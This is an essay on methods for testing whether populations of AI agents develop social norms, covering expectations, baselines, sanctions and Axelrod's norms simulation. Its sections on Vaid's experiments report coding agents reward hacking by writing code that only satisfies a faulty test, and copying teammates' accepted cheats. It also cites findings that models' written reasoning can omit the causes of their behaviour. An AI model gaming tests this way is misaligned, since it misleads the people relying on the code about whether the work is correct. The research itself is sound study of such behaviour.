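These conditions don't exclude races, such as the one between high-frequency trading firms to react to price changes a few thousandths of a second before their rivals. A dedicated cable cut a signal's round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon reduced it to 8.5. The firms affect one another's profits, and none of them would pay for speed without competitors, so the pressure is social. But if the firms agreed to be slow, the agreement would last only until one of them bought a faster link. Every such market therefore moves toward the highest speed that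 technology allows, and the firms didn't choose this outcome, just as the animals didn't choose the watering hole.

Anagnou and Salge therefore also require that different communities in similar conditions be able to settle on different patterns, as countries did when choosing which side of the road to drive on. They call a pattern that meets all their conditions an axiomatic norm.

### Three tests in order

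The definition leads to a procedure that investigators can follow with any population. Suppose twenty agents share a database that only one can use at a time. At first, their sessions vary from 5 to 60 seconds. An agent can refuse to pass its results to another that it thinks has used the database for too long.

1. **Does the variation shrink?** If sessions still range from 5 to 60 seconds after a month, there is no regularity to explain and the investigation ends. Suppose that they settle at around 20 seconds.
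2. **Does the pattern disappear if agents can no longer affect one another's stakes?** The investigators block all refusals. If session lengths drift apart, the agents were maintaining the pattern. If they stay at 20 seconds, the investigators have to ask whether the same agents maintained the pattern earlier. If so, it still counts, just as people may keep to a rule long after anyone has enforced it. If not, something else produces it. The database may disconnect everyone after 20 seconds, which Anagnou and Salge would call environmental scaffolding. Or the agents may have brought the habit with them from their training, which makes it an emulated regularity.
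3. **Do other populations settle on something else?** The investigators start many new populations in similar conditions. If some settle at 20 seconds and others at 45, the pattern is a norm. If refusals push every population down to the shortest session in which an agent can get anything done, it is social scaffolding, like the trading race.

The third test requires some populations to reach 45 seconds by themselves from a similar start. It isn't enough that a population would stay there if somebody put it there.

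Doing the tests in this order saves work, because if the database imposes a pattern, researchers don't need to run a hundred populations to explain it. But the last two tests require a lot of control over the agents. Anagnou and Salge acknowledge that most published studies weren't designed for these tests, so the procedure is often inconclusive when applied to existing results.

### What the behavioural approach lets in

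Mormon crickets that run out of protein and salt start to eat one another. Each cricket chases the one in front and flees the one behind, so they march in a band up to 10 kilometres long. Crickets that stop get eaten, which encourages the rest to keep marching. Westra and Andrews accept that marching is therefore a normative regularity. They think this seems absurd only to people who already assume that norms involve thoughts about rules, and they would rather begin with a category that is too broad than miss something.

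Anagnou and Salge's third test might exclude the crickets, if hungry swarms always end up marching, but it wouldn't exclude a protection racket. Suppose gangs in several towns collect money from shopkeepers and break the windows of those who don't pay. Shopkeepers and gangs can affect one another, the shopkeepers' windows and the gangs' income are at stake, and payments would stop if the gangs could no longer punish anyone. If the customary payment is 5% of takings in one town and 10% in the next, the payments pass all three tests. Yet few people would say that these towns have different norms about what shopkeepers ought to pay.

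The tests miss the difference because they leave out the "ought". Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, argue that a norm has a noncoercive authority, or "oughtness", that gives people a reason to act. A shopkeeper predicts the gang will come back on Friday but doesn't think anybody owes it money.

The third test can also be too strict. Sripada and Stich report that almost all societies forbid sex between members of the nuclear family. If every society had this rule, it would count as social scaffolding under the test and not as a norm, however harshly people enforced it. There is good evidence that brothers and sisters married openly in Roman Egypt, so the rule can probably pass. But it seems odd that its status in every other society should depend on that.

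The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a position between the two camps. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, she distinguishes implicit from explicit normativity. Implicit normativity requires only that individuals comply with a pattern of behavior and that others enforce it. Monkeys new to a group would have it if they adopted the group's food preferences because the others rewarded them for doing so. Explicit normativity also requires commentary, such as telling someone that what they did was wrong, and Heyes thinks commentary needs language. Her distinction is awkward to apply to LLM agents because they can comment fluently on a rule whether or not they comply with it or enforce it.

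Anagnou and Salge recommend running the behavioural tests first and then looking for the mechanism. This seems the right order for software, because blocking a channel between two agents is much easier than establishing what either of them believes. But passing the behavioural tests shows only that a population has a socially maintained pattern. The population has a social norm in Bicchieri's sense only if its members also respond to information about what the others do and approve of. The shopkeepers would fail this requirement, because they would keep paying even if they learned that the whole town disapproved.

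### Whether language models have anything at stake

The second test assumes that agents have something to lose. People can lose money, friends or their health, but what a language model can lose is less obvious. Anagnou and Salge concede that language models have no needs and no stake in whether they continue to exist, but think the models have "as-if" stakes because they can behave as though something mattered to them.

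By the behavioural criterion, a thermostat has a stake in the temperature of a room, because it changes its behaviour when the temperature drops. Critics could object that this makes the criterion too easy to meet. But a stake is only one of the conditions for having norms, and thermostats don't reward or punish one another for the settings they choose. By the same criterion, if an agent apologises more profusely after harsher penalties but goes on doing the same thing, the penalties aren't acting on a stake.

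A language model's stakes can come from its prompt or its training. In many experiments, researchers tell agents to collect as many points as possible, which gives them a stake in points for as long as the instruction remains in their context. Anagnou and Salge call this a context-level stake. The scoring rules largely determine what agents do in such an experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models would behave without scoring.

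An emulated stake comes from training and persists across conversations. For example, developers often train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and a model may then act as if pleasing the user mattered to it. It may also have picked up human tendencies from the text it learned to predict.

Some agents get their goals partly from the prompt and partly from training. For example, a company might prompt an agent that negotiates purchases to "get a good deal" without telling it how to score one. What the agent treats as a good deal, and how much it also tries to help the supplier's agent, depend on its training. Most deployed agents probably get their goals this way.

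The evidence for emulated stakes is suggestive. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was shown several supposed participants all giving the same wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly by itself. In many cases it switched to the wrong answer, though nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. Anagnou and Salge think the model behaves as if agreeing with the group mattered. But it might have treated the other answers as evidence, as a sensible person who was unsure would.

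A second experiment, *Large language models exhibit normative conformity* (2026), deals with this problem by using questions with no correct answer. Models took part in a simulated meeting and heard their peers argue for the other option. Five of the six models conformed more in at least some conditions where others could hold their vote against them, for example when ballots were named rather than secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review. The arguments were the same whether the ballot was secret or named, so the extra conformity is hard to explain as a response to evidence, and the models behaved as if they were protecting their reputations.

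Other results are harder to interpret. In one simulation, the prompt told agents that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required them to cross a lethal zone, compliance fell to 33% in GPT-4o and several other models. Anagnou and Salge read this as a survival-like stake rather than a survival instinct like an animal's, and suggest that the models may have acquired it from text in which death has bad associations. Models may also recognise a well-known scenario and reproduce what people have written about it.

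An emulated stake is not enough to make a norm. The "participants" in the conformity experiment were lines of text, so the model could not affect them and they could not do anything to it. The experiment found an emulated regularity, because the people who wrote the training text maintained the pattern among themselves but no community of agents has. If the same models worked in a group whose members could reward agreement, their inherited tendency to conform might become the basis of a real norm.

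Training is arguably a kind of social maintenance, since people reward the answers they like. Anagnou and Salge agree, but they compare it with training a dog. The dog already wants the treat, whereas the developer also supplies the model's reason to want the reward. Nobody hands out rewards after training, so the second test has to examine what deployed agents do to one another.

The source of a stake matters to anyone who wants to change a pattern. Suppose fifty agents rate one another's work, and the operator deletes the line "Keep your rating above 4" from their prompts. If the agents stop reacting to low ratings, the prompt had supplied the stake, and any norm that depended on the ratings will probably fade. If they still change their work after a low rating, the stake may come from training, and the operator would have to retrain or replace the model to remove it. Comparing versions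 of the model from before and after fine-tuning could then help show which stage of training produced the stake.

### Learning a hidden norm

A population whose members come and go can keep a norm only if newcomers pick it up. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well language models do this. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, laid out on a grid with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and must also deal with a rule that nobody tells it about.

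These 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training. Some restrict where an agent may go, for example by forbidding a particular door. Some prescribe a rhythm of moving and waiting, or a queue that zigzags across the room, and others specify which social group may use which seats. An agent can always break the rule, but doing so puts a red X on the agent, visible to everyone, and takes away some of its reward.

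The newcomer has 200 steps in which to learn the rule. At each step it sees what everyone does and who gets an X, and it writes down its guess at the rule. It then uses its final guess in new episodes, where it succeeds only if it completes the task without breaking the rule. The designers arranged these episodes so that the shortest path always breaks the rule.

| Newcomer | Success with no violations, familiar layout |
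|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Humans, best result for each rule | 88.0% |

Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals if violations are ignored, so the tasks themselves weren't the problem for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule.

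The human figure of 88% is less comparable than it looks because Li and colleagues counted only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so each rule got about four attempts. An average person would presumably score lower. The study included people to check that they could solve the problems, and the result confirms this for most of the rules.

The models' guesses improved most after they were penalized themselves, less after another agent was penalized, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It then saw agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they relied on what they saw others do, or equally on that and their own mistakes. Fine-tuning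 a small model on related exercises raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

A population of such learners could keep a norm going, but if newcomers have to break a rule before they understand it, the established members have to put up with more violations and punish more of them. Rare but serious violations would be a particular problem, because a newcomer might do the damage before learning the rule.

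A population can have a norm even if a newcomer fails to learn it. Every NormGym community had a rule and a penalty for breaking it, including those where the best model failed. The newcomer may have lost earlier observations, since its prompt included only the last ten steps and a record of violations. It may also have learned the rule but applied it badly, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did even when it had the rule from the start. If an investigator sends a test agent into a real population and it appears to learn nothing, the investigator can't tell whether the agent failed for one of these reasons or the population has no norm.

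A newcomer's success also doesn't prove that the other agents have a norm. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions, much as Hadfield and Weingast define law, and by that definition every community in their simulation has one. But the other agents follow fixed scripts, and the simulation imposes the penalties. Without the penalties, the scripted agents would presumably keep queueing in zigzags, so the pattern would fail Anagnou and Salge's second test even if a clever newcomer had learned exactly where to stand.

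## Showing that a pattern is shared and measuring the expectations behind it

An agent that learns where to stand in a zigzag queue has learned a regularity, whether or not a norm is behind it. Investigators therefore have to establish the regularity first, and they can get even this wrong if they count the wrong agents or define the situation badly.

### Deciding what to count

Suppose two companies own 50 agents each, and all 100 agents share a limited amount of computing time. Over a week, 48 of the first company's agents and 12 of the second's use no more than their share. There is a strong pattern in the first group and hardly any in the second, but the combined figure of 60 out of 100 looks like a loose pattern across the whole population.

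An agent with no work waiting has no reason to take more than its share, so its restraint is not evidence of a norm. If 30 of the 60 agents that held back had no work waiting, then only 30 of the 70 that could have gained by taking more held back, or 43%. Investigators should decide which agents and situations to count before they look at the data, because anyone who tries enough subgroups will find one that looks unanimous by chance. They should also count actions rather than statements, since, as Anagnou and Salge point out, talking about a norm is not the same as complying with it.

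Researchers running simulations usually say that a norm has emerged once a fixed proportion of the agents has adopted a behaviour. According to Anagnou and Salge, these thresholds range from 35% to 100%. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a sensible threshold depends on the simulation. If agents choose among ten equally attractive options, about 10% will pick each one by chance, so 35% is a marked departure. With only two options, a behaviour that 35% of agents have adopted is in the minority. Full adoption is a natural standard for agents that copy one another perfectly, but learning agents often keep exploring. If they choose at random 10% of the time among ten options, adoption can't rise above 91%.

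No threshold turns a regularity into a social norm, though. Toothbrushing would pass at 90%.

### What the agents do alone

Suppose that 24 copies of a language model talk to one another, and 22 of them choose the same one of two options. If isolated copies choose that option 90% of the time, this result is unremarkable, because we should expect about 22 of 24 to choose it without any interaction (24 × 0.9 = 21.6). The chance of at least 22 choosing it is 56%, and all 24 will do so 8% of the time. If isolated copies are evenly split, the chance that 22 or more would agree on either option without interaction is only about 1 in 28,000, so the result is strong evidence that the copies influenced one another.

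Investigators can find the baseline by putting the question to many fresh copies. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked models a single question repeatedly and compared the spread of answers before and after showing them a manufactured consensus. They found that frontier models conform. Asking only once before and once after could easily miss this. If a consensus lowers a model's preference for one of two options from 90% to 60%, one answer from before and one from after will still match 58% of the time.

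The isolated copies also need the same settings as the population. Many experimenters turn off the randomness in a model's output, so that it always gives its most probable answer. A model that gives one option a 51% probability and the other 49% will then choose the first every time, and 24 copies with identical prompts will all give the same answer without interacting.

A baseline from isolated agents can mislead if they differ from the others in anything besides contact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating, such as by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen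 a teammate's work.

An extra sentence in the team instructions, rather than being in a team, explains the first cheats. It stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents who didn't get it cheated in 4 of 68.

### Measuring expectations in people

If agents agree more than the baseline predicts, they are probably influencing one another, but this leaves open what they expect. Researchers who study people can ask. Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* mentions mothers who avoid giving newborns colostrum, the first milk, which some believe is dirty. A survey about this practice might include four questions:

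| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Is the first milk good for a baby? | A factual belief |
| Should a mother give it to her baby? | A personal normative belief |
| Out of ten mothers in this village, how many give it? | An empirical expectation |
| Out of ten mothers in this village, how many think a mother should give it? | A normative expectation |

A woman may know the advantages of early breastfeeding and still avoid it because of what the other mothers do and think, so the last two questions are necessary.

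People's guesses about what others do and approve of can be careless or self-serving. Someone who takes more than their share may like to think that everybody does. Researchers can discourage this by first finding out what members of the group do and approve of, then paying a bonus to anyone whose guess is close. They can't pay for accuracy when they ask about a person's own opinion, because they have nothing to check the answer against.

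The economists Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to pay people for judging what is appropriate without first polling anyone. They described situations to 199 people, who rated each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A participant earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of one randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in the session. Someone who thinks tipping is silly would still rate it as appropriate if they expected the others to. The scale has no neutral midpoint because participants might all have chosen one just to match each other.

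The situations were versions of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5 and the decider can give or take. Both versions allow exactly the same final amounts. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to scores from −1 to 1, which averaged:

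| Decider's and other player's final amounts | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Ending up with $6 is mildly appropriate for a decider who gave away $4, but mildly inappropriate for one who took $1. An investigator who defined the situation only by the final amounts would have missed this difference.

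Krupka and Weber model the value of an action as the value of the money it brings plus γ times its appropriateness rating, where γ measures how much the person cares about what is appropriate. If we value money in dollars and set γ to 2.8, keeping all $10 in the standard version is worth 10 − 2.8 × 0.80 = 7.76, while an equal split is worth 5 + 2.8 × 0.87 = 7.44. In the bully version, keeping everything is worth 7.48 and an equal split 7.60. The same person would keep everything in the standard version and share equally in the bully version. When Krupka and Weber compared the ratings with the choices of people who hadn't supplied them, the ratings explained much of how behaviour differed between versions of the game.

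In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings of actions separately from deciders, recipients and bystanders. The ratings were stable across the three roles, which is evidence that people were not just rating actions to suit their own position.

The method measures what people think others consider appropriate. It doesn't measure what they expect others to do or what they privately consider appropriate themselves. In the office where twenty people stay late because each wrongly thinks the others approve of it, everyone would rate leaving at six as inappropriate and collect the bonus. Twenty-four copies of one software model may match one another's ratings just because they are copies, without having any expectations about the group. Their ratings would be weak evidence of a norm unless they differed from those of isolated copies.

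### When the two expectations conflict

Everyone in a city may condemn bribery and also expect everyone else to pay bribes. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, also used the dictator game to find out which expectation matters more in such cases. They shifted deciders' expectations towards selfishness or fairness, and in some cases made the expectation about behaviour conflict with the expectation about approval. They found that deciders' expectations about what other deciders would do significantly predicted their own choices, but their expectations about what other deciders thought they should do had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the expected behaviour.

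This result is consistent with Bicchieri's definition, which requires both expectations. If fairness depends on both, hearing that others are selfish should be enough to end it, even if those others approve of fairness. The opposite conflict, in which deciders believe that others are fair but that those others see nothing wrong with selfishness, is more informative. If deciders stay fair in that case, fairness is a descriptive norm for them. Also, the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none, since a small experiment can miss a modest one.

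### What could count as an expectation in software

In a rule-based program, an expectation can be a stored number. An agent might record the share of others that held back in its last twenty encounters, and hold back only if that share is above one half. A second number could record how many of those others have sent messages objecting to overuse. A programmer can read both numbers and the rule that uses them. Even a number called "expected_approval" is not an expectation if it never changes when the agent gets new evidence, or if it doesn't affect what the agent does.

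Policies trained by reinforcement learning usually have no such labelled number. Experimenters can instead change what an agent has seen others do and check whether its next action changes. A policy without memory can react to what it currently observes, but it can't carry an expectation from one encounter to the next. Normative expectations are harder to detect. If every sign of disapproval comes with a loss of reward, an agent that avoids disapproval may only be predicting the loss.

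LLM agents can answer all four survey questions, but their answers are weak evidence. Because a model is trained on many similar surveys and stories, it can write a plausible answer about mothers in a village it has no information about. Even its description of its own group may be unrelated to what it does next. Vaid cites research showing that models' written reasoning can leave out the causes of their behaviour, and therefore puts more weight on experiments that change what agents see.

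Asking an agent what it expects can also change how it acts. An agent that has written that its colleagues disapprove of overuse has that sentence in its context and may act on it. To avoid this, an investigator can copy an agent along with its memory, ask one copy what it expects, and let the other act without being asked. The stated expectations are stronger evidence if they predict the actions of the copies that nobody questioned.

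### Varying both expectations

The more direct approach is to change the expectations. Investigators take agents from the population, with their memories, and give each one two pieces of information. One is whether most or few of the other agents hold back from using extra computing time. The other is whether most or few of them think that agents should hold back. This makes four combinations. The following rates of holding back are invented, to show what the results might look like:

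| What the agent learns about the others | Custom | Descriptive norm | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most hold back, and most think agents should | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Most hold back, but few think agents should | 91% | 87% | 35% |
| Few hold back, but most think agents should | 90% | 22% | 30% |
| Few hold back, and few think agents should | 91% | 20% | 18% |

If the pattern is a custom, the agents behave much the same whatever they learn about the others. A shared moral rule would produce the same result, so this test can't distinguish it from a custom. If the pattern is a descriptive norm, the agents respond to what others do and almost ignore what others approve of.

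With a social norm, approval matters much more when others also comply. Approval raises the compliance rate by 53 points when most agents hold back (from 35% to 88%), but by only 12 points when few do (from 18% to 30%). The difference between these effects is 41 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points for 84 agents in each combination. An experiment of this size could therefore detect a clear social norm but might miss a weak one.

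The agents might also respond to approval alone, holding back about 85% of the time whenever most others think they should, regardless of what the others do. This could mean that they treat the statement about others' views as an instruction, which is plausible for models trained to be obliging. The pattern would not be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

Agents may react differently to a statement from an experimenter than to evidence from their own group. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Investigators would do better to show agents real messages and actions, chosen to give the intended impression.

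Researchers also need a comparison with a pattern that nobody in the population follows. If telling agents that most others follow a rule makes them adopt an invented rule as readily as the one under study, the test has measured a general tendency to conform.

### Conformity to scripted majorities

Language models do have such a tendency. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment with unanimous wrong answers from the previous section. They adapted it from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Asch's participants conformed in about 32% of the trials where the others were wrong.

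Zhu and colleagues tested small models from four families. The baseline was each model's correct answer to a factual question when asked alone. In a control condition for one model, the scripted participants gave a random mix of wrong answers, and the model's accuracy hardly fell as their number grew. This shows that the model was responding to agreement among the answers, and that group dialogue alone wasn't enough to confuse it.

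The size of the majority can greatly affect conformity. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that in one version of a similar test, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of agreeing peers dropped from six to three. But dissent doesn't always reduce conformity. In another version, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the number of agreeing peers dropped from six to five.

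These experiments vary only what others do, not what they approve of, so at most they give evidence of empirical expectations. The models also seem to treat others' answers as evidence of the correct one. Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more on questions where they had been less confident. Across 57 subject areas, Llama-3-8B-Instruct conformed more where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity).

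Some of the effect may come from the model continuing a repeated pattern in the text rather than from expectations about the other participants. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with a single sentence stating that all previous participants had chosen that answer, conformity fell substantially. Both versions contain the same information about what the others did, so a model that acted on an expectation about them should have responded about equally to both, unless it treated the summary as less reliable.

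Anagnou and Salge think the models inherited their tendency to conform from human text. Their evidence is that instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reduced conformity sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. This suggests that the models tended to conform before instruction tuning, but it doesn't show whether they learned to do so from accounts of social pressure or from repetitive text in general.

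### Secret and named votes

The votes on questions with no correct answer come closer to measuring normative expectations. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had a model take part in a meeting of twenty that was choosing a fruit to display in a room. In the prompt, they gave the model a private preference, such as an apple, and told it that a few other participants preferred a banana. The model then voted. They ran each condition 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any preference the model already had for one of them.

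With four peers, four of the six models voted with the peers more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but conformed much more when it was also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models conformed more when the peers had seen the room and knew its wall colour and lighting. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't respond to any of these changes.

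Putting the model's name on its ballot changed only what its peers would learn about its vote, so the extra conformity suggests something like a normative expectation, a belief that the others would want the model to agree with them. The model had to supply this belief itself, because nobody in the scenario said that people ought to vote with the group, and the sentence about the performance review contained no warning that disagreement would count against anyone.

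A model that associates caution with named votes and reviews might behave the same way without any view about what its peers think is right. It would help to add a condition in which the peers say they want everyone to vote for their own favorite fruit. If the named ballot then stopped making a difference, the expectation of disapproval would be a much better explanation.

Bito and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B and found that naming the ballot and giving the peers better information shifted it in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different mechanisms. But the prompts also contained different sentences, which alone would produce some difference in the early layers.

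### Cheating that spreads after rejection

Vaid's agents could see a shared record of their team's submitted code, which showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each submission. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Results from several of the experiments, which mainly used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, can be arranged as a rough two-by-two test, though they are not fully comparable because the conditions differed in other ways.

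| | No sign that the system accepts cheats | A sign that it does |
|---|---|---|
| **No teammate's cheat in view** | 6% cheated | 44% cheated, after reading the sentence about acceptance |
| **A teammate's cheat in view** | 34% cheated, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 94% cheated, after seeing an accepted cheat |

The reviewer in the bottom left cell approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. When an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, more than half of the agents copied it. Rejection reduced cheating but didn't stop it, so approval can't be the whole explanation.

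The agents may have followed what their teammates did, as with a descriptive norm. But the cheat also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid accepts that this may explain part of the result, and several comparisons suggest that it explains a lot. A working cheat with no named author raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 of 84 cases when they saw it as a teammate's work and in 72 of 84 when they saw it as their own earlier attempt, so attributing it to a teammate added only 14 percentage points.

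Agents also cheated in 14% of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with 0% when the record was empty. None of those teammates had cheated, so the agents can't have been copying them. They may have learned that honest work would fail.

Acceptance has a clearer effect. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also measured internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B on a scale from 0, for working alone, to 1, for being told that cheating was permitted. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap.

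Vaid concludes that the automated check supplied the "group norm". That conclusion seems too strong under Bicchieri's definition, because the approval came from the system and not from the other agents. Such approval is more like an official's permission than a shared belief about what one ought to do.

The agents' responses to their teammates' opinions are a better guide to normative expectations. When the cheater posted a message endorsing the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. When an honest agent posted a warning instead, only 18 of 84 cheated. Disapproval may explain some of this drop, but the warning also told the agents that the test was faulty. In a separate experiment without any teammate's disapproval, a note admitting the fault reduced cheating from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% in GPT-5.6 Luna.

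Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate cheat and the system approve it. This most resembles the column for a custom or a moral rule in the invented results above, since the teammate's behaviour and the system's approval made no difference. A team that mixed the two models might show a fairly high overall rate of cheating, even though only some of its members were open to influence.

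Vaid's experiments are thus good evidence that agents respond to official acceptance and to being shown a method, weaker evidence of a descriptive norm, and little evidence of a social norm. An experimenter could separate these explanations by teaching every agent the cheat in advance and removing the acceptance labels. The agents would then differ only in what they had learned about how many teammates cheated and how many objected to it.

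## Testing whether agents keep a pattern in place through rewards and punishments

Some of Vaid's agents cheated less after a teammate posted a warning. Even if they were reacting to disapproval, that wouldn't show that disapproval keeps a pattern going in a population that has had time to settle. The direct test is to remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another and see whether the pattern fades. Anagnou and Salge use this to test for social maintenance.

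### Removing the sanctions

Suppose thirty coding agents submit changes to a shared program, and any agent can delay another's change by an hour. After a month, 95% of changes come with a test. Because the agents are software, investigators can copy the whole population, including its memories, and disable the delays in the copy. If the share of changes with tests falls to 40% in the copy and stays at 95% in the original, the delays were keeping the pattern in place. Anagnou and Salge suggest doing the same with systems already in use by reconstructing a past state from the logs and replaying it with the sanctions disabled.

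If the share stays at 95% in both, the hold-ups may never have mattered, perhaps because the underlying model learned to write tests in training. Or they may have mattered at first, and the agents have since internalised the rule, like people who queue even where nobody would object.

Investigators can use logs of the population's history to tell these readings apart. Suppose only 35% of changes had tests in the first week, and agents attached a test to their next change 80% of the time after a hold-up but 40% otherwise. Then the agents were probably learning the rule from the hold-ups. If 95% of changes had tests on the first morning, the agents didn't need hold-ups to learn the rule. If the logs are missing or unclear, investigators can start new populations in which hold-ups never work and compare them with the one that lost its hold-ups after a month.

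| Hold-ups disabled from the start | Hold-ups disabled after a month | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests stay rare | Tests become rare | Sanctions maintain the pattern now |
| Tests stay rare | Tests stay common | Sanctions established the pattern, and the agents internalised it |
| Tests are common | Tests stay common | The pattern never needed sanctions |

An LLM agent may store an internalised rule, such as "always attach a test", as a line in its memory. Investigators can check this by clearing the memories of a few agents and seeing whether they still follow the rule. If an agent learned its policy through reinforcement learning and is no longer being trained, the removal test is nearly useless, because the agent would behave the same way whether or not it was rewarded or punished.

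Agents that can still learn also need a chance to discover that the sanctions are gone. An agent that always attaches a test never finds out. If each agent makes ten changes a day and forgets the test 1% of the time, it will take ten days on average for an agent to first omit a test and go unpunished. An investigator who stops after a week could conclude that the agents have internalised the norm when they just don't know the sanctions are gone. Telling the agents that hold-ups no longer work would help them learn this sooner, as would adding a scripted agent that leaves out its tests where the others can see.

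### Axelrod's simulation

The best-known model of norms and punishment is the simulation that Axelrod published in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt it from his description. It has twenty agents, each with two traits. Boldness determines how much risk of being seen an agent will accept, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Each trait takes one of eight values from 0 to 1, which the program assigns at random at the start. A round works as follows:

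1. An agent gets an opportunity to defect. The program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other agent would see the defection.
2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. It then gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Each agent that sees the defection decides whether to punish it. Punishing costs the punisher 2 and the defector 9.
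4. The other agents get their own opportunities to defect in the same way.

After four rounds, the program adds up the payoffs and creates a new generation. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring with the same traits, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program keeps the population at twenty and occasionally changes traits at random.

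If everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gets 3 − 19 = −16 per round, whereas if nobody defects, each gets 0. Punishment can easily deter defection. When all the others are fully vengeful and *S* is only 10%, a defector is punished 1.9 times on average, losing 17.1 to gain 3.

Punishment is hard to sustain because it lowers the punisher's own score. Suppose all the others have a boldness of 4/7 and never punish. A lone agent that punishes every defection it sees will see about 3.1 per round and lose 6.2 points by punishing them. The 19 others lose more in total, but only about 1.5 points each. The punisher falls behind them by 4.7 points per round and will probably leave no offspring. As vengefulness dies out, bold agents do better, and the norm collapses.

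Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and confirmed this.

He then added punishment for agents that fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, each of the other 18 agents may notice, again with probability *S*, and can punish it. Punishing again lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the offender's by 9. If the others always punish, an agent that overlooks a defection loses 18 × 9 × *S* = 162*S* on average, while one that punishes it loses 2. An agent therefore does better by punishing unless *S* is below about 1.2%. In all five of Axelrod's runs with this rule, the norm was firmly established after 100 generations.

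Only one of the two versions includes the punishment of non-punishers, so comparing them is a removal test. It tests for a norm only in Axelrod's sense, because his agents know the chance of being seen but have no beliefs about what the others do or approve of, and no agent changes its behaviour during its lifetime. If someone switched off all punishment halfway through a generation, the agents would carry on as before, and only their offspring could behave differently.

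### Punishing those who don't punish

The extra rule also needs enforcers, and each further level of enforcement requires much more watching. Up to 19 agents can witness a single defection, and up to 18 others can catch each witness overlooking it, which makes 342 possible punishments. One more level would make 5,814.

Axelrod stopped the regress of who punishes the non-punishers by using one number, vengefulness, for punishing both defectors and agents that fail to punish them. An agent in his simulation therefore can't do the first and leave the second to others. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents that obeyed the rule but left enforcement to others would do better than agents that also enforced it. Later replications have produced conflicting results on whether the link is necessary.

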